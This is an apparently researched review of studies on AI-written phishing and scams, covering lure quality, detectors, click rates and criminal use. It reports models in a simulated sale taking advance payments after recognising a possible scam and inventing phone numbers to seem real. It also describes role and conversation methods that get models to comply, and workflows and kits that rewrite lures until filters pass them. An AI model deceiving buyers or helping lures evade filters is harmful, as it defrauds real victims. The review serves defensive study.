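| Kimi K3 | 9 | 4 | 99 | 4 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 0 | 104 | 2 | 13 |

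Apart from Grok and Muse, the models refused or warned the buyer in only 2% of conversations. Opus took the buyer's money far less often than Sonnet and GPT because it usually dropped the demand for advance payment, but the three would look almost equally unsafe if judged by refusal rate. Squire recommends scoring what happens to the victim's money instead of counting refusals.

Muse didn't always stop selling after it warned the buyer. In four conversations it went straight back to the sale, and in three of those the buyer paid.

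GPT agreed to payment on delivery 29 times and Opus 88 times, but GPT's result is less reassuring. All 29 agreements were with the most suspicious of Squire's four types of buyer, who didn't want to send money to a stranger. The other three types paid GPT every time. The suspicious buyer avoided paying in advance by persisting, which a real victim may not do.

In 472 conversations, Squire found signs that the seller had recognised a possible scam, and in 133 of those the seller took the money anyway. Sonnet accounted for 65 of the 133. In one of these, its reasoning included "I do intend to deliver". Squire treats this as an invented excuse, but the instructions never mention a scam or state that the furniture doesn't exist. An honest seller could want a delivery fee in advance, although few would discourage buyers from collecting the furniture themselves. Some of the 737 payments are therefore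 better evidence of the canteen problem than of willingness to commit fraud.

The invented identities are harder to defend, because they are deceptive whether or not the furniture exists. When the suspicious buyer wanted proof that the seller was a real person, Kimi made up a phone number in 16 conversations and got paid in all 16.

These results can't show how the companies' models changed between 2025 and 2026. Many of Heiding and Lermen's requests named phishing openly, while Squire's instructions only described a sale, so GPT-5 may have done relatively well and GPT-6.1 poorly because of how obvious the fraud was. Squire's buyers were also models, and they knew they were in a simulation. Some sellers, most often Opus, suspected a test too, so Opus may have looked safer than it would be with a real buyer.

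## Do stronger models and more elaborate prompting produce better lures?

Stronger models probably write somewhat better phishing emails, but in most comparisons a detection program or another model judged the emails. The evidence on elaborate prompting is even weaker, because researchers have seldom compared it with a single plain request. This section is about ability, so refusals matter only where they affect which emails were scored.

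### Emails from 200 Instagram accounts

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, by Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, is the largest comparison of tailored phishing written by different models. They picked 200 public Instagram accounts at random from a pool of 10,000 and collected up to 20 posts from each. Five models, all from 2024 or earlier, wrote emails based on these posts. GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash were commercial, while Gemma 7B and Llama 3.3 were openly downloadable.

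Each email combined one of seven strategies, such as impersonation or a tempting offer, with one of five kinds of personal context, such as the target's location or interests. The models received nearly identical instructions and could decline to write an email when the posts contained too little information. They produced 17,916 emails, none of which the researchers sent.

Three models other than the one that wrote the email then judged it on eight yes-or-no points, and the majority decided each point. An email counted as persuasive if it gave the reader a clear and compelling reason to act, and its sender counted as credible if the name, affiliation and tone were realistic. Two people also scored 150 of the emails, and the models' verdicts matched theirs on 97.75% of the points.

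| Writer | Emails | Persuasive | Emotionally manipulative | Credible sender | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,634 | 99.7% | 99.2% | 87.7% | 92.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3,959 | 98.6% | 96.2% | 77.8% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1,423 | 97.5% | 93.7% | 79.9% | 89.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 5,045 | 96.3% | 97.8% | 59.4% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 4,855 | 78.5% | 73.8% | 57.3% | 75.3% |
| Real phishing | 3,937 | 32.7% | 54.4% | 15.4% | 8.6% |

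The researchers conclude that the commercial models did better and that the open ones were inconsistent. Llama fits this description, since some of its emails passed on all eight points while many others identified the sender only by a hobby-based nickname. But Gemma was almost as persuasive as Gemini, and more emotionally manipulative than either Gemini or Claude. Both open models fell well short only on sender credibility. Chen and colleagues, summarising these results, add that open models varied in how natural their language was, but all five models scored at least 99.98% on that point.

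Larger models didn't consistently do better either. Gemma, with 7 billion parameters, did better than Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, on all four measures in the table. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash were the small, cheap models in their families.

With yes-or-no scoring, four of the five models are so close to 100% on persuasiveness that the test can't distinguish them. GPT-4's emails might be far more persuasive than Gemma's or no more persuasive. Sender credibility separates the models better, but most of the judges' 27 disagreements with the human scorers were about it, which implies an error rate of at least 9% on that criterion. The judges were too lenient about as often as they were too strict, so these errors probably don't explain the gap of nearly 20 percentage points between Claude and Gemma.

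The judges also differed between models. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini judged the open models' emails, but when one of those three had written the email, Llama replaced it as a judge. If Llama scored leniently, this favored the commercial models.

A bigger problem is that each model selected which emails to write. Assuming all five models attempted every combination of strategy and context for all 200 people, Gemini produced an email about 20% of the time and Gemma about 72%. Gemini may have scored well partly because it wrote only when it had good material. A fairer comparison would use only the combinations of person, strategy and context for which all five models produced an email.

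The study's 70 participants compared model-written emails with real phishing, not one model with another, so their ratings don't show which model writes better lures. They rated 35 model-written emails, seven from each model, at 2.75 out of 5 for suspiciousness, compared with 4.44 for real phishing. They rated harmless office emails slightly more suspicious than the model-written ones, at 3.11, but that difference may mean little because old office emails look odd to a stranger.

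The participants weren't the people the emails were written for, so they couldn't tell which details were wrong. An account's posts typically named eight or nine people, places, organisations and the like, while the emails named between 17 and 50, mostly invented. The emails usually included only one or two details about the person from the posts. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, where people read emails about their own jobs, incorrect details were a common reason for distrust.

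The comparison with real phishing may also exaggerate the models' advantage, because the study's "real spear phishing" was probably mostly generic. The researchers had models pick out the spear phishing from 6,000 reported emails, and they selected 65.6%. Personalisation was part of the definition, yet only 8.6% of the selected emails later counted as personalised. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails.

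### Older and newer models

Heiding and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. They gave five models the same instructions and the same 50 invented recipients, then asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious each email was. A rating above 50 out of 100 counted as detection.

| Writer | Emails | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50 | 50% | 100% |
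| Llama 3.1 405B | 50 | 22% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 14% | 100% |
| o1-preview | 50 | 4% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 2% | 100% |
| Human experts | 9 | 55% | 100% |
| Phishing from public databases | 53 | 69% | 81% |

Newer models' emails were much harder to detect than older ones' when GPT-4o rated them, but barely harder when Claude did. GPT-4o flagged half of the emails by GPT-3.5, the oldest of the five models, and hardly any by o1-preview or Claude. Claude flagged every email from all five models, with average suspicion ratings between 79 and 84.

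Neither GPT-4o nor Claude is a good substitute for a person in judging phishing emails. GPT-4o flagged over half of the experts' emails, but the experts' email got as many clicks as the automated ones in the experiment with volunteers. Claude rated the experts' carefully written emails as more suspicious than everyday phishing.

Heiding and colleagues also report that 71% of their model-written emails in 2024 needed no changes, up from 25% in 2023. They scored the emails themselves, and every 2023 percentage is a multiple of 25, so that year's figures may be based on as few as four emails. The prompts were also much more detailed in 2024, which could explain some of the improvement.

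The researchers sent participants emails written by only one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had chosen after internal tests. Comparing several models would have required more than the study's 101 participants.

Chen and colleagues' review includes the newest models in any of these comparisons. They used one automated workflow to generate phishing with six models, including GPT-5.4, and tested whether ten detection programs could tell it from harmless messages. On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. One detector, SecureNet, scored 0.64 on phishing by Llama and by Ministral, a small model from Mistral, but only 0.35 on GPT-5.4's and 0.19 on Claude's. Another, T5-Phishing, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.41 on GPT-5.4's phishing and below zero on Llama's and Ministral's. Which model writes the least detectable phishing therefore depends on the detector, and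 these scores don't measure whether anyone would click.

Studies that measure people's clicks have mostly compared models with human writers. In March 2023 the security-training company Hoxhunt published a test of ChatGPT on over 53,000 email users in more than 100 countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *Study finds humans beat ChatGPT when creating phishing attacks* (2023). SC Media reported click rates of 4.2% for emails by professional testers and 2.9% for ChatGPT's. If the two groups were roughly equal in size, chance can't explain that gap, though the choice of themes might. Hoxhunt has reportedly run later rounds with newer systems, which would help compare models if the recipients and the kinds of email stayed the same.

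Searches found no academic study, from 2026 or earlier, that repeats one human test of phishing across several generations of models.

### Size and training

Research on political persuasion offers some indirect evidence, because researchers have tested many models on people. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) found diminishing returns to model size, with the leading models barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The larger models' small advantage could have come entirely from writing coherently and staying on topic. Even fairly small models can now do both in a short email, so extra size might add little to a phishing message.

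*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found a more reliable but still modest benefit from scale. A tenfold increase in scale was associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points in persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed in the later stages of their training were about 3.1 points apart, almost as much as the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in scale.

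*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that newer Claude models changed opinions more than an earlier, smaller one did, and that suitable training can make a small open model as persuasive as a much larger one. If this holds for phishing, an attacker running a small model on a private machine might not be at much of a disadvantage. It may not hold, though, because a phishing email may need only a plausible sender and a routine request, rather than the arguments it takes to change someone's view of a policy.

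There is little direct evidence on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. Chen and colleagues review several projects that trained models on phishing, but some used GPT-2, a 2019 model, and others aimed to produce test material for detectors. Sniegowski's large study of fine-tuned models did involve people, but the summary by Czybik and colleagues includes no comparison with the same models before fine-tuning.

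Model strength matters more clearly for fake login pages, where GPT-4.1 far outperformed the small models. A login page needs working code, whereas almost any current model can write a grammatical email.

### Nine kinds of control

A user can also try to get a better lure from the same model. Chen and colleagues sort the published methods into nine groups by what the user controls.

| Group | What the user controls |
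|---|---|
| Task | What the model has to write |
| Role | The identity or purpose stated in the request |
| Context | The situation, the organisation and the persuasion principles |
| Target information | Facts about the recipient |
| Interaction | The course of the conversation with the model |
| Output properties | The wording and style of the finished text |
| Communication | The form in which the lure reaches people, such as a phone call or QR code |
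| Workflow | The sequence of automated steps |
| Model | The model itself, through further training |

Many methods combine techniques from several groups, and Chen and colleagues classify each method under the group that the study mainly tested. Tailored emails, for example, belong under target information even if the request also describes a situation. The group numbers don't rank the groups by sophistication or success. Chen and colleagues rate the difficulty of methods separately, from the easiest, a direct request, to the hardest, intensive training.

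A more difficult method doesn't necessarily produce a better lure. The role and interaction methods mainly get a model to answer when it might refuse, so they affect whether the model complies more than how good the email is. An attacker using an uncensored model could skip them without necessarily getting a worse email. Some workflow methods are meant to produce more emails or to get past a filter.

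### Drafts with a critic

*SpearBot* (2024), by Qi and colleagues, describes the most elaborate workflow that has a simpler version for comparison. GPT-4 wrote emails to 100 invented students and workers, using ten strategies for each. Three critic models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-3.5) then judged whether each email was phishing and gave reasons. GPT-4 revised the email until all three accepted it or it had gone through ten rounds. Only 11% of the emails passed after one round.

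To test whether the critics helped, the researchers gave the emails to a detector that also ran on GPT-4. It caught 70.3% of the emails written without critics, 59.4% of those written with one GPT-4 critic and 45.0% of those written with all three.

The revisions made the emails harder for GPT-4 to detect, which is unsurprising because GPT-4 had been one of the critics. But this doesn't show that the emails became more persuasive. Making a request weaker or vaguer can make a message look less like phishing, but it might also reduce clicks.

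*SpearBot* also used human raters, but they saw only the finished emails. Twenty people with a background in cybersecurity rated how safe the messages seemed, from 0 (very dangerous) to 4 (very safe). The model's emails averaged 2.2, while phishing emails from a collection of "Nigerian" scams dating from 1998 to 2008 averaged 1.3. GPT-4's emails would probably have scored higher than these older scams without any critics.

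In a separate check of 100 of the emails, three graduate students identified between 89% and 95% as phishing. Qi and colleagues take this as proof that the emails would work, but it could equally mean that readers with some training could tell they were phishing.

### Tests with people

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *How well does GPT phish people?*, based their GPT-3 prompts on cognitive biases, which are predictable errors of judgement such as overvaluing whatever is scarce. In this early experiment, human writers did better than GPT-3. The study didn't test GPT-3 with plain requests, so it can't show whether using the biases made GPT-3's emails any better.

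The gift-card experiment in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* compares GPT-4 alone with GPT-4 plus the V-Triad. The combined email got only about four more clicks, and it also had a logo, so the V-Triad may not explain the difference.

The survey by Francia and colleagues is the cleanest test with human participants. The same model wrote every email, and only the amount of detail it received about the target varied, so a change of model can't explain the modest rise in convincingness.

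*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* includes a rough test of simpler instructions, with models as judges. The researchers had GPT-4 produce 1,750 reworded versions of their requests, most of which left out one of three main parts. The judges rated the resulting emails as persuasive as GPT-4's originals (99.6% compared with 99.7%) and slightly more personalised, but sender credibility fell from 88% to 69%. Because the published scores combine all the versions, it is unclear which omission lowered credibility, or whether the rewording did. Still, much of the elaborate design seems to have made no difference to how persuasive the judges found the emails.

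Chen and colleagues identify the same gap across the field, where researchers have shown that automated workflows can produce phishing in quantity but rarely compare them with a single request to the same model. Such a comparison would need to keep the recipients, the facts about them and the theme the same, and change only the workflow. It would also need to count clicks rather than rely on another model's ratings, which a more detailed workflow can easily raise.

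The extra prompting is cheap enough that even a small improvement could pay for itself. *SpearBot*'s emails cost 13 to 15 cents each at the time, about ten cents more than Heiding and colleagues' emails. On that team's middle estimate of what phishing earns, a click is worth about $3.20, so an extra ten cents per email would break even if it raised the click rate by about three percentage points. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take thousands of recipients, far more than any of the studies of prompting have had.

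## How far do the results carry over to real campaigns?

The comparisons in these experiments probably carry over to real campaigns better than the click rates do. When two emails go to similar people under the same conditions, most of the distortions affect both. But a click rate such as 54% depends on who the recipients were, what they had agreed to and whether a filter could have stopped the email first.

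### What raises and lowers a click rate

Most of the experiments made delivery easier than it is for a criminal. The two large university experiments bypassed the filters. Heiding and colleagues sent their emails in batches of ten to avoid spam filters, and between 10:30 am and 2 pm to get as many clicks as possible. A fraudster can copy the timing, but reaching a million people in batches of ten would be slow. If filters stop nine in ten emails and 10% of the delivered emails get a click, only 1% of all the emails sent get one.

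Volunteers also make an attacker's job easier. The 101 people in that experiment expected marketing emails and had supplied details that helped the software find them, advantages an attacker wouldn't have when emailing strangers.

Picking the most promising drafts, as reporters did for the test on older volunteers, also raises click rates. This makes the result less representative of what the chatbots usually write. But Reuters points out that a criminal group might well pick its drafts the same way, so the selection doesn't make the test less like a real campaign.

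Other features of the experiments push click rates down. Employees at the German university got a warning the week before, and every email in the gift-card experiment had a footer that identified it as research. Researchers also have to treat people decently, so they can't use some of the cruellest lures. Most of the email experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, which may also have lowered the rates.

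These distortions don't necessarily cancel out. Nearly all of them inflate the result for the 101 volunteers. The German university's 10.4% for emails tailored by models is harder to judge, because the open filters raised it and the warning probably lowered it.

Companies' phishing tests provide a rough baseline. The 5.8% success rate that Reuters quotes for Proofpoint's clients comes from millions of test emails. Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026) gives a similar click rate of 5.42% from another security company, Fortra, based on more than 7,500 simulated campaigns with 14 million recipients. Both rates are a little above the German university's rates for generic emails and about a tenth of the 54%.

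The baseline has its own problems, because employers decide how difficult their tests are, and the companies that publish the results sell protection against phishing. It also covers only tests, not real phishing messages, whose success rate Reuters considers impossible to know.

Some published click rates look much higher only because they are cumulative, counting everyone who clicked at least once over a long period. *Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026), by the phishing-simulation company Pistachio, found cumulative rates from 26% in design departments to 41% in construction. Someone who has a 3% chance of clicking on each email and gets one test a month has about a 31% chance of clicking at least once in a year.

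### From a click to a loss

Many people who click a phishing link don't go on to submit any information. In Fortra's data, 1.99% of recipients submitted a password, or roughly 37% of those who clicked. NCC Group, a security consultancy, found about half as many captured credentials as clicks in its own data, and a third as many in two sectors, including health. In the lateral phishing experiment, about 44% of those who clicked entered data.

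If those proportions held for the 330 people who clicked on the German university's model-written emails, an attacker would have collected about 120 to 165 passwords. But the proportion depends on the lure, as the supervisor's email and the job offer showed, so two emails with the same click rate could produce very different numbers of stolen passwords.

*Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks, which also concluded that organisations should measure leaked credentials and reports of suspicious emails, not only clicks. Most experiments on model-written phishing do not measure what happens after the click.

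A stolen password doesn't necessarily lead to a loss either. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) finds that multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code, blocks over 99% of unauthorised access attempts. Some phishing services get around it by intercepting the whole login as it happens.

One volunteer, an 85-year-old retired physician, clicked on an email that Meta AI had written for the study. He told Reuters that the previous Christmas he had entered his credit card details in response to a real phishing email about a delivery fee, and that his bank had blocked the $200 charge. That scam would count as a success by every measure in these experiments, even though the fraudster got no money from it.

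Even a low click rate can be disastrous if the one person who clicks has access to an organisation's payments. This is partly why some security teams care more about reports than clicks. Sophos' *Phake phishing phundamental or pholly* explains that the company's main measure is how many users report a phishing email, since a report lets the security team act. Fortra found that 10.5% of users reported simulated phishing. Pistachio found that after 12 months of testing, users reported suspicious emails nearly twice as often as they clicked on them.

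None of the large field experiments has compared how often recipients report model-written and human-written emails, although the survey by Francia and colleagues suggests that tailoring an email makes recipients less likely to report it.

### Where "54% against 12%" comes from

Perhaps the best-known statistic about AI phishing is its 54% click rate, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The main industry source is Microsoft's October 2025 *Digital Defense Report*, which gives the figures for "AI-automated phishing emails" and "standard attempts". Microsoft doesn't say in that passage how many people received the emails or who they were.

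Microsoft's two click rates almost certainly come from the experiment with 101 volunteers. Microsoft cites no source for them, but in the same paragraph it says that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, and it cites the 2024 preprint by Heiding and colleagues for that claim. All three numbers appear in their work. Microsoft is very unlikely to have found the same two click rates in its own data, and the paragraph describes no such measurement.

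The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* presented 54% as something the company was "seeing" when criminals use AI in their phishing operations. The post cites only Microsoft's own 2025 report. It also describes the difference between 12% and 54% as a 450% increase, but 54% is 4.5 times 12%, which is a 350% increase.

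Chen and colleagues then cited the April post in their review as industry evidence about AI-enabled phishing operations, so the result of a small academic experiment was presented in the academic literature as an observation of real crime. In the trade press, SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* had already repeated the result, reporting that AI-generated emails are 4.5 times more likely to fool recipients and attributing the findings to Microsoft.

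Readers who see the statistic in this form can't tell that it rests on 14 clicks among 26 people and three among another 26. With groups this small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 14. The statistic also leaves out the human experts, whose email also got clicks from 54% of recipients. The experiment shows that a good phishing email did much better than a poor one and that a model could write a good one, but not that AI made phishing 4.5 times as effective as skilled people could.

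### Filters and model-written text

Filters can block phishing emails before anyone sees them, so it matters whether they recognise model-written ones. Chen and colleagues tested five detectors from academic research and five from industry on public collections of phishing and harmless messages. They used each detector as released, with no extra training. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients. As before, the maximum is 1, and 0 is chance.

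| Detector | Origin | Human-written text | Model-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | Academic | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| ScamLLM | Academic | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| SpamAssassin | Industry | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Phishing Email Agent | Industry | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Rspamd | Industry | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| T5-Phishing | Academic | 0.08 | −0.04 |

Nine of the ten detectors did worse on the model-written collections, and Phishing Email Agent did slightly better. Some detectors scored so low on human-written phishing that their scores could not fall much further. The researchers caution that the collections differ in more than who wrote them, so the drop doesn't prove that model-written phishing is harder to detect.

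The controlled comparisons are more informative because all three automated rewriting methods started from the same 1,600 phishing messages. ScamLLM scored 0.57 when the rewriting mostly swapped words for synonyms, and 0.01 when a model had more freedom to rephrase, so the rewriting must have made the difference.

Phishing written by DeepSeek is another example of how much the results depend on which model wrote the text. SecureNet, the best of the ten detectors on human-written text, caught only 7.4% of DeepSeek's phishing. XGBoost caught 87.8%, but its overall score on that material was only 0.20, which suggests that it also flagged a lot of harmless email.

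Chen and colleagues examined the emails that PhishingV3, one of the industry detectors, missed but SecureNet caught. These emails were 23 to 41 percentage points less likely to contain urgent language, depending on the model that wrote them, and they less often included requests for a login or information. People in several of the studies also found urgency suspicious, so a calm email might be more likely to get past both the software and the reader.

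These detectors mostly read text, but a large email provider's filter can also check the sender, the links and how many similar messages are arriving. The benchmark therefore can't measure what share of model-written phishing reaches real inboxes. Some evidence suggests that a lot of it could. The German university's filters flagged almost nothing in a separate check, and Heiding and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Opara and colleagues in which phishing written by GPT-4o got past the filters of major email providers.

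### How the writing differs

Model-written phishing differs from human-written phishing in some recognisable ways. The studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed found that it had fewer spelling and grammar mistakes, less punctuation, fewer numbers, and more verbs and pronouns. Its sentence lengths and vocabulary are closer to those of ordinary business email. Models also tend to combine more persuasion principles, while human phishers rely heavily on authority and scarcity.

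Opara and colleagues built a detector based on writing style that was 96% accurate. But style can show at most that a model wrote the text, and many people now use models to write legitimate email. A filter that blocked everything in this style would block many of those messages and miss phishing written by people.

Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with persuasion. They scored messages on all 21 pairings of the six principles, including each principle paired with itself. In human-written text, phishing scored higher than harmless email on every pairing they report. In model-written text, phishing scored higher on only two, lower on 12 and about the same on seven. Models made phishing more persuasive, but for most pairings they raised the scores of harmless email even more. As more offices use models for routine messages, persuasive wording will probably become a weaker sign of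 fraud.

A language model can also filter phishing emails. In tests from the third quarter of 2024, Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 381 emails by the sender's address, subject line and text. It detected 353 of the 363 phishing emails (97.25%) and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. The ten it missed were all everyday phishing emails from public databases.

That result is weakest on false alarms, because only 18 of the 381 emails were legitimate. With so few, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. At that rate, an office that receives a thousand harmless emails a day could lose 180 of them, and would soon switch the filter off. The researchers acknowledge the imbalance and recommend testing on a more even mix.

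In a smaller test with five models and 20 emails, the models also did much better when asked how suspicious an email was than when asked what its purpose was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and newer ones may do better, but this result can't show by how much.

### What criminals do with models

Criminals use language models for phishing. Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and think of credible answers to victims' questions. One of them, Duncan Okindo, said it was the AI tool that scammers there used most. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said people were using Claude to make their messages more believable.

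These accounts mostly describe people using AI as an assistant, whereas the experiment with 101 volunteers tested fully automated emails. In April 2026, Microsoft similarly reported seeing criminals use AI to research targets, write better lures and sort through stolen data, but people were typically still running the attacks.

Phishing campaigns may be shifting more of their work to ready-made products. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes TheMailer, a $6,000 kit that the security company Varonis examined. Buyers run it on their own servers and connect it to commercial models, including Claude and ChatGPT. The kit tests emails against spam filters, rewrites the ones that fail and removes patterns typical of machine writing. It costs much less than the $16,120 that Heiding and colleagues estimate for developing their own software,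 although the two products do different jobs.

Rewriting is the most worrying of the advertised features because it changed the scores so much in Chen and colleagues' benchmark. But an advertisement for a kit shows only that someone expects to sell it, not how often its emails get through or how many people respond.

Much of what makes a criminal campaign work, including its infrastructure, has little to do with wording. Tycoon2FA, a subscription service that intercepted logins to defeat multifactor authentication, generated tens of millions of phishing emails a month. Microsoft links it to nearly 100,000 compromised organisations since 2023, and at its peak it accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked each month. Microsoft and its partners seized 330 of the service's web addresses in early 2026. Microsoft later said the seizures contributed to sustained declines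 in several major phishing techniques.

Some common real attacks also have no counterpart in the experiments. In ClickFix, a fake error message or job application tricks people into running a command on their own computer that installs malicious software. Microsoft found that ClickFix accounted for 47% of the initial break-ins in one set of its 2025 security alerts, compared with 35% for phishing. In device code phishing, victims enter a code on a login page and unknowingly give the attacker access to their account without revealing a password. Nobody knows whether a model that writes convincing conference invitations would be as good at writing these lures.

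### Why counting AI phishing doesn't settle the matter

Estimates of how much phishing involves AI differ widely. Chen and colleagues cite a report by KnowBe4, which sells security training, in which 82.6% of the phishing emails analysed showed signs of AI use. They also cite FBI figures that associate phishing involving language models with a little over $10.3 million in reported losses in 2025. For comparison, Americans aged 60 and over reported losing at least $4.9 billion to all kinds of online fraud in 2024, according to FBI data quoted by Reuters.

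The two estimates measure different things, and both rely on inferring AI use without knowing how the message was written. AI-detection software may flag an email that a person wrote and then tidied up with a chatbot. Victims who file complaints usually don't know whether AI wrote the message, so the FBI's figure is probably far too low.

Academic work on real malicious email faces the same difficulty, because a collection of emails can show how the writing has changed but doesn't record how many recipients sent money. *Do Spammers Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Hao and colleagues, Internet Measurement Conference, 2025) studied how common model-written text is in malicious emails, including business email compromise, in which criminals use or imitate a company's email account to commit fraud. Chen and colleagues cite it among the evidence that model-written phishing reads much like routine correspondence.

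The biggest gap is that none of these observations can show whether using a model raised the success rate. Criminals don't run randomized comparisons of emails written with and without AI. A gang that adopts a chatbot may also buy a better phishing kit, choose new targets or send ten times as many emails, and any of these changes could bring in more money. Lawrence Zelvin, head of the cyberfraud unit at the bank BMO, told Reuters that the bank blocks between 150,000 and 200,000 phishing emails to its employees every month and that the number keeps rising. He is convinced that criminals are using AI, which could well explain the volume, but the bank can't tell from blocked emails whether its employees would have been more likely to believe them.
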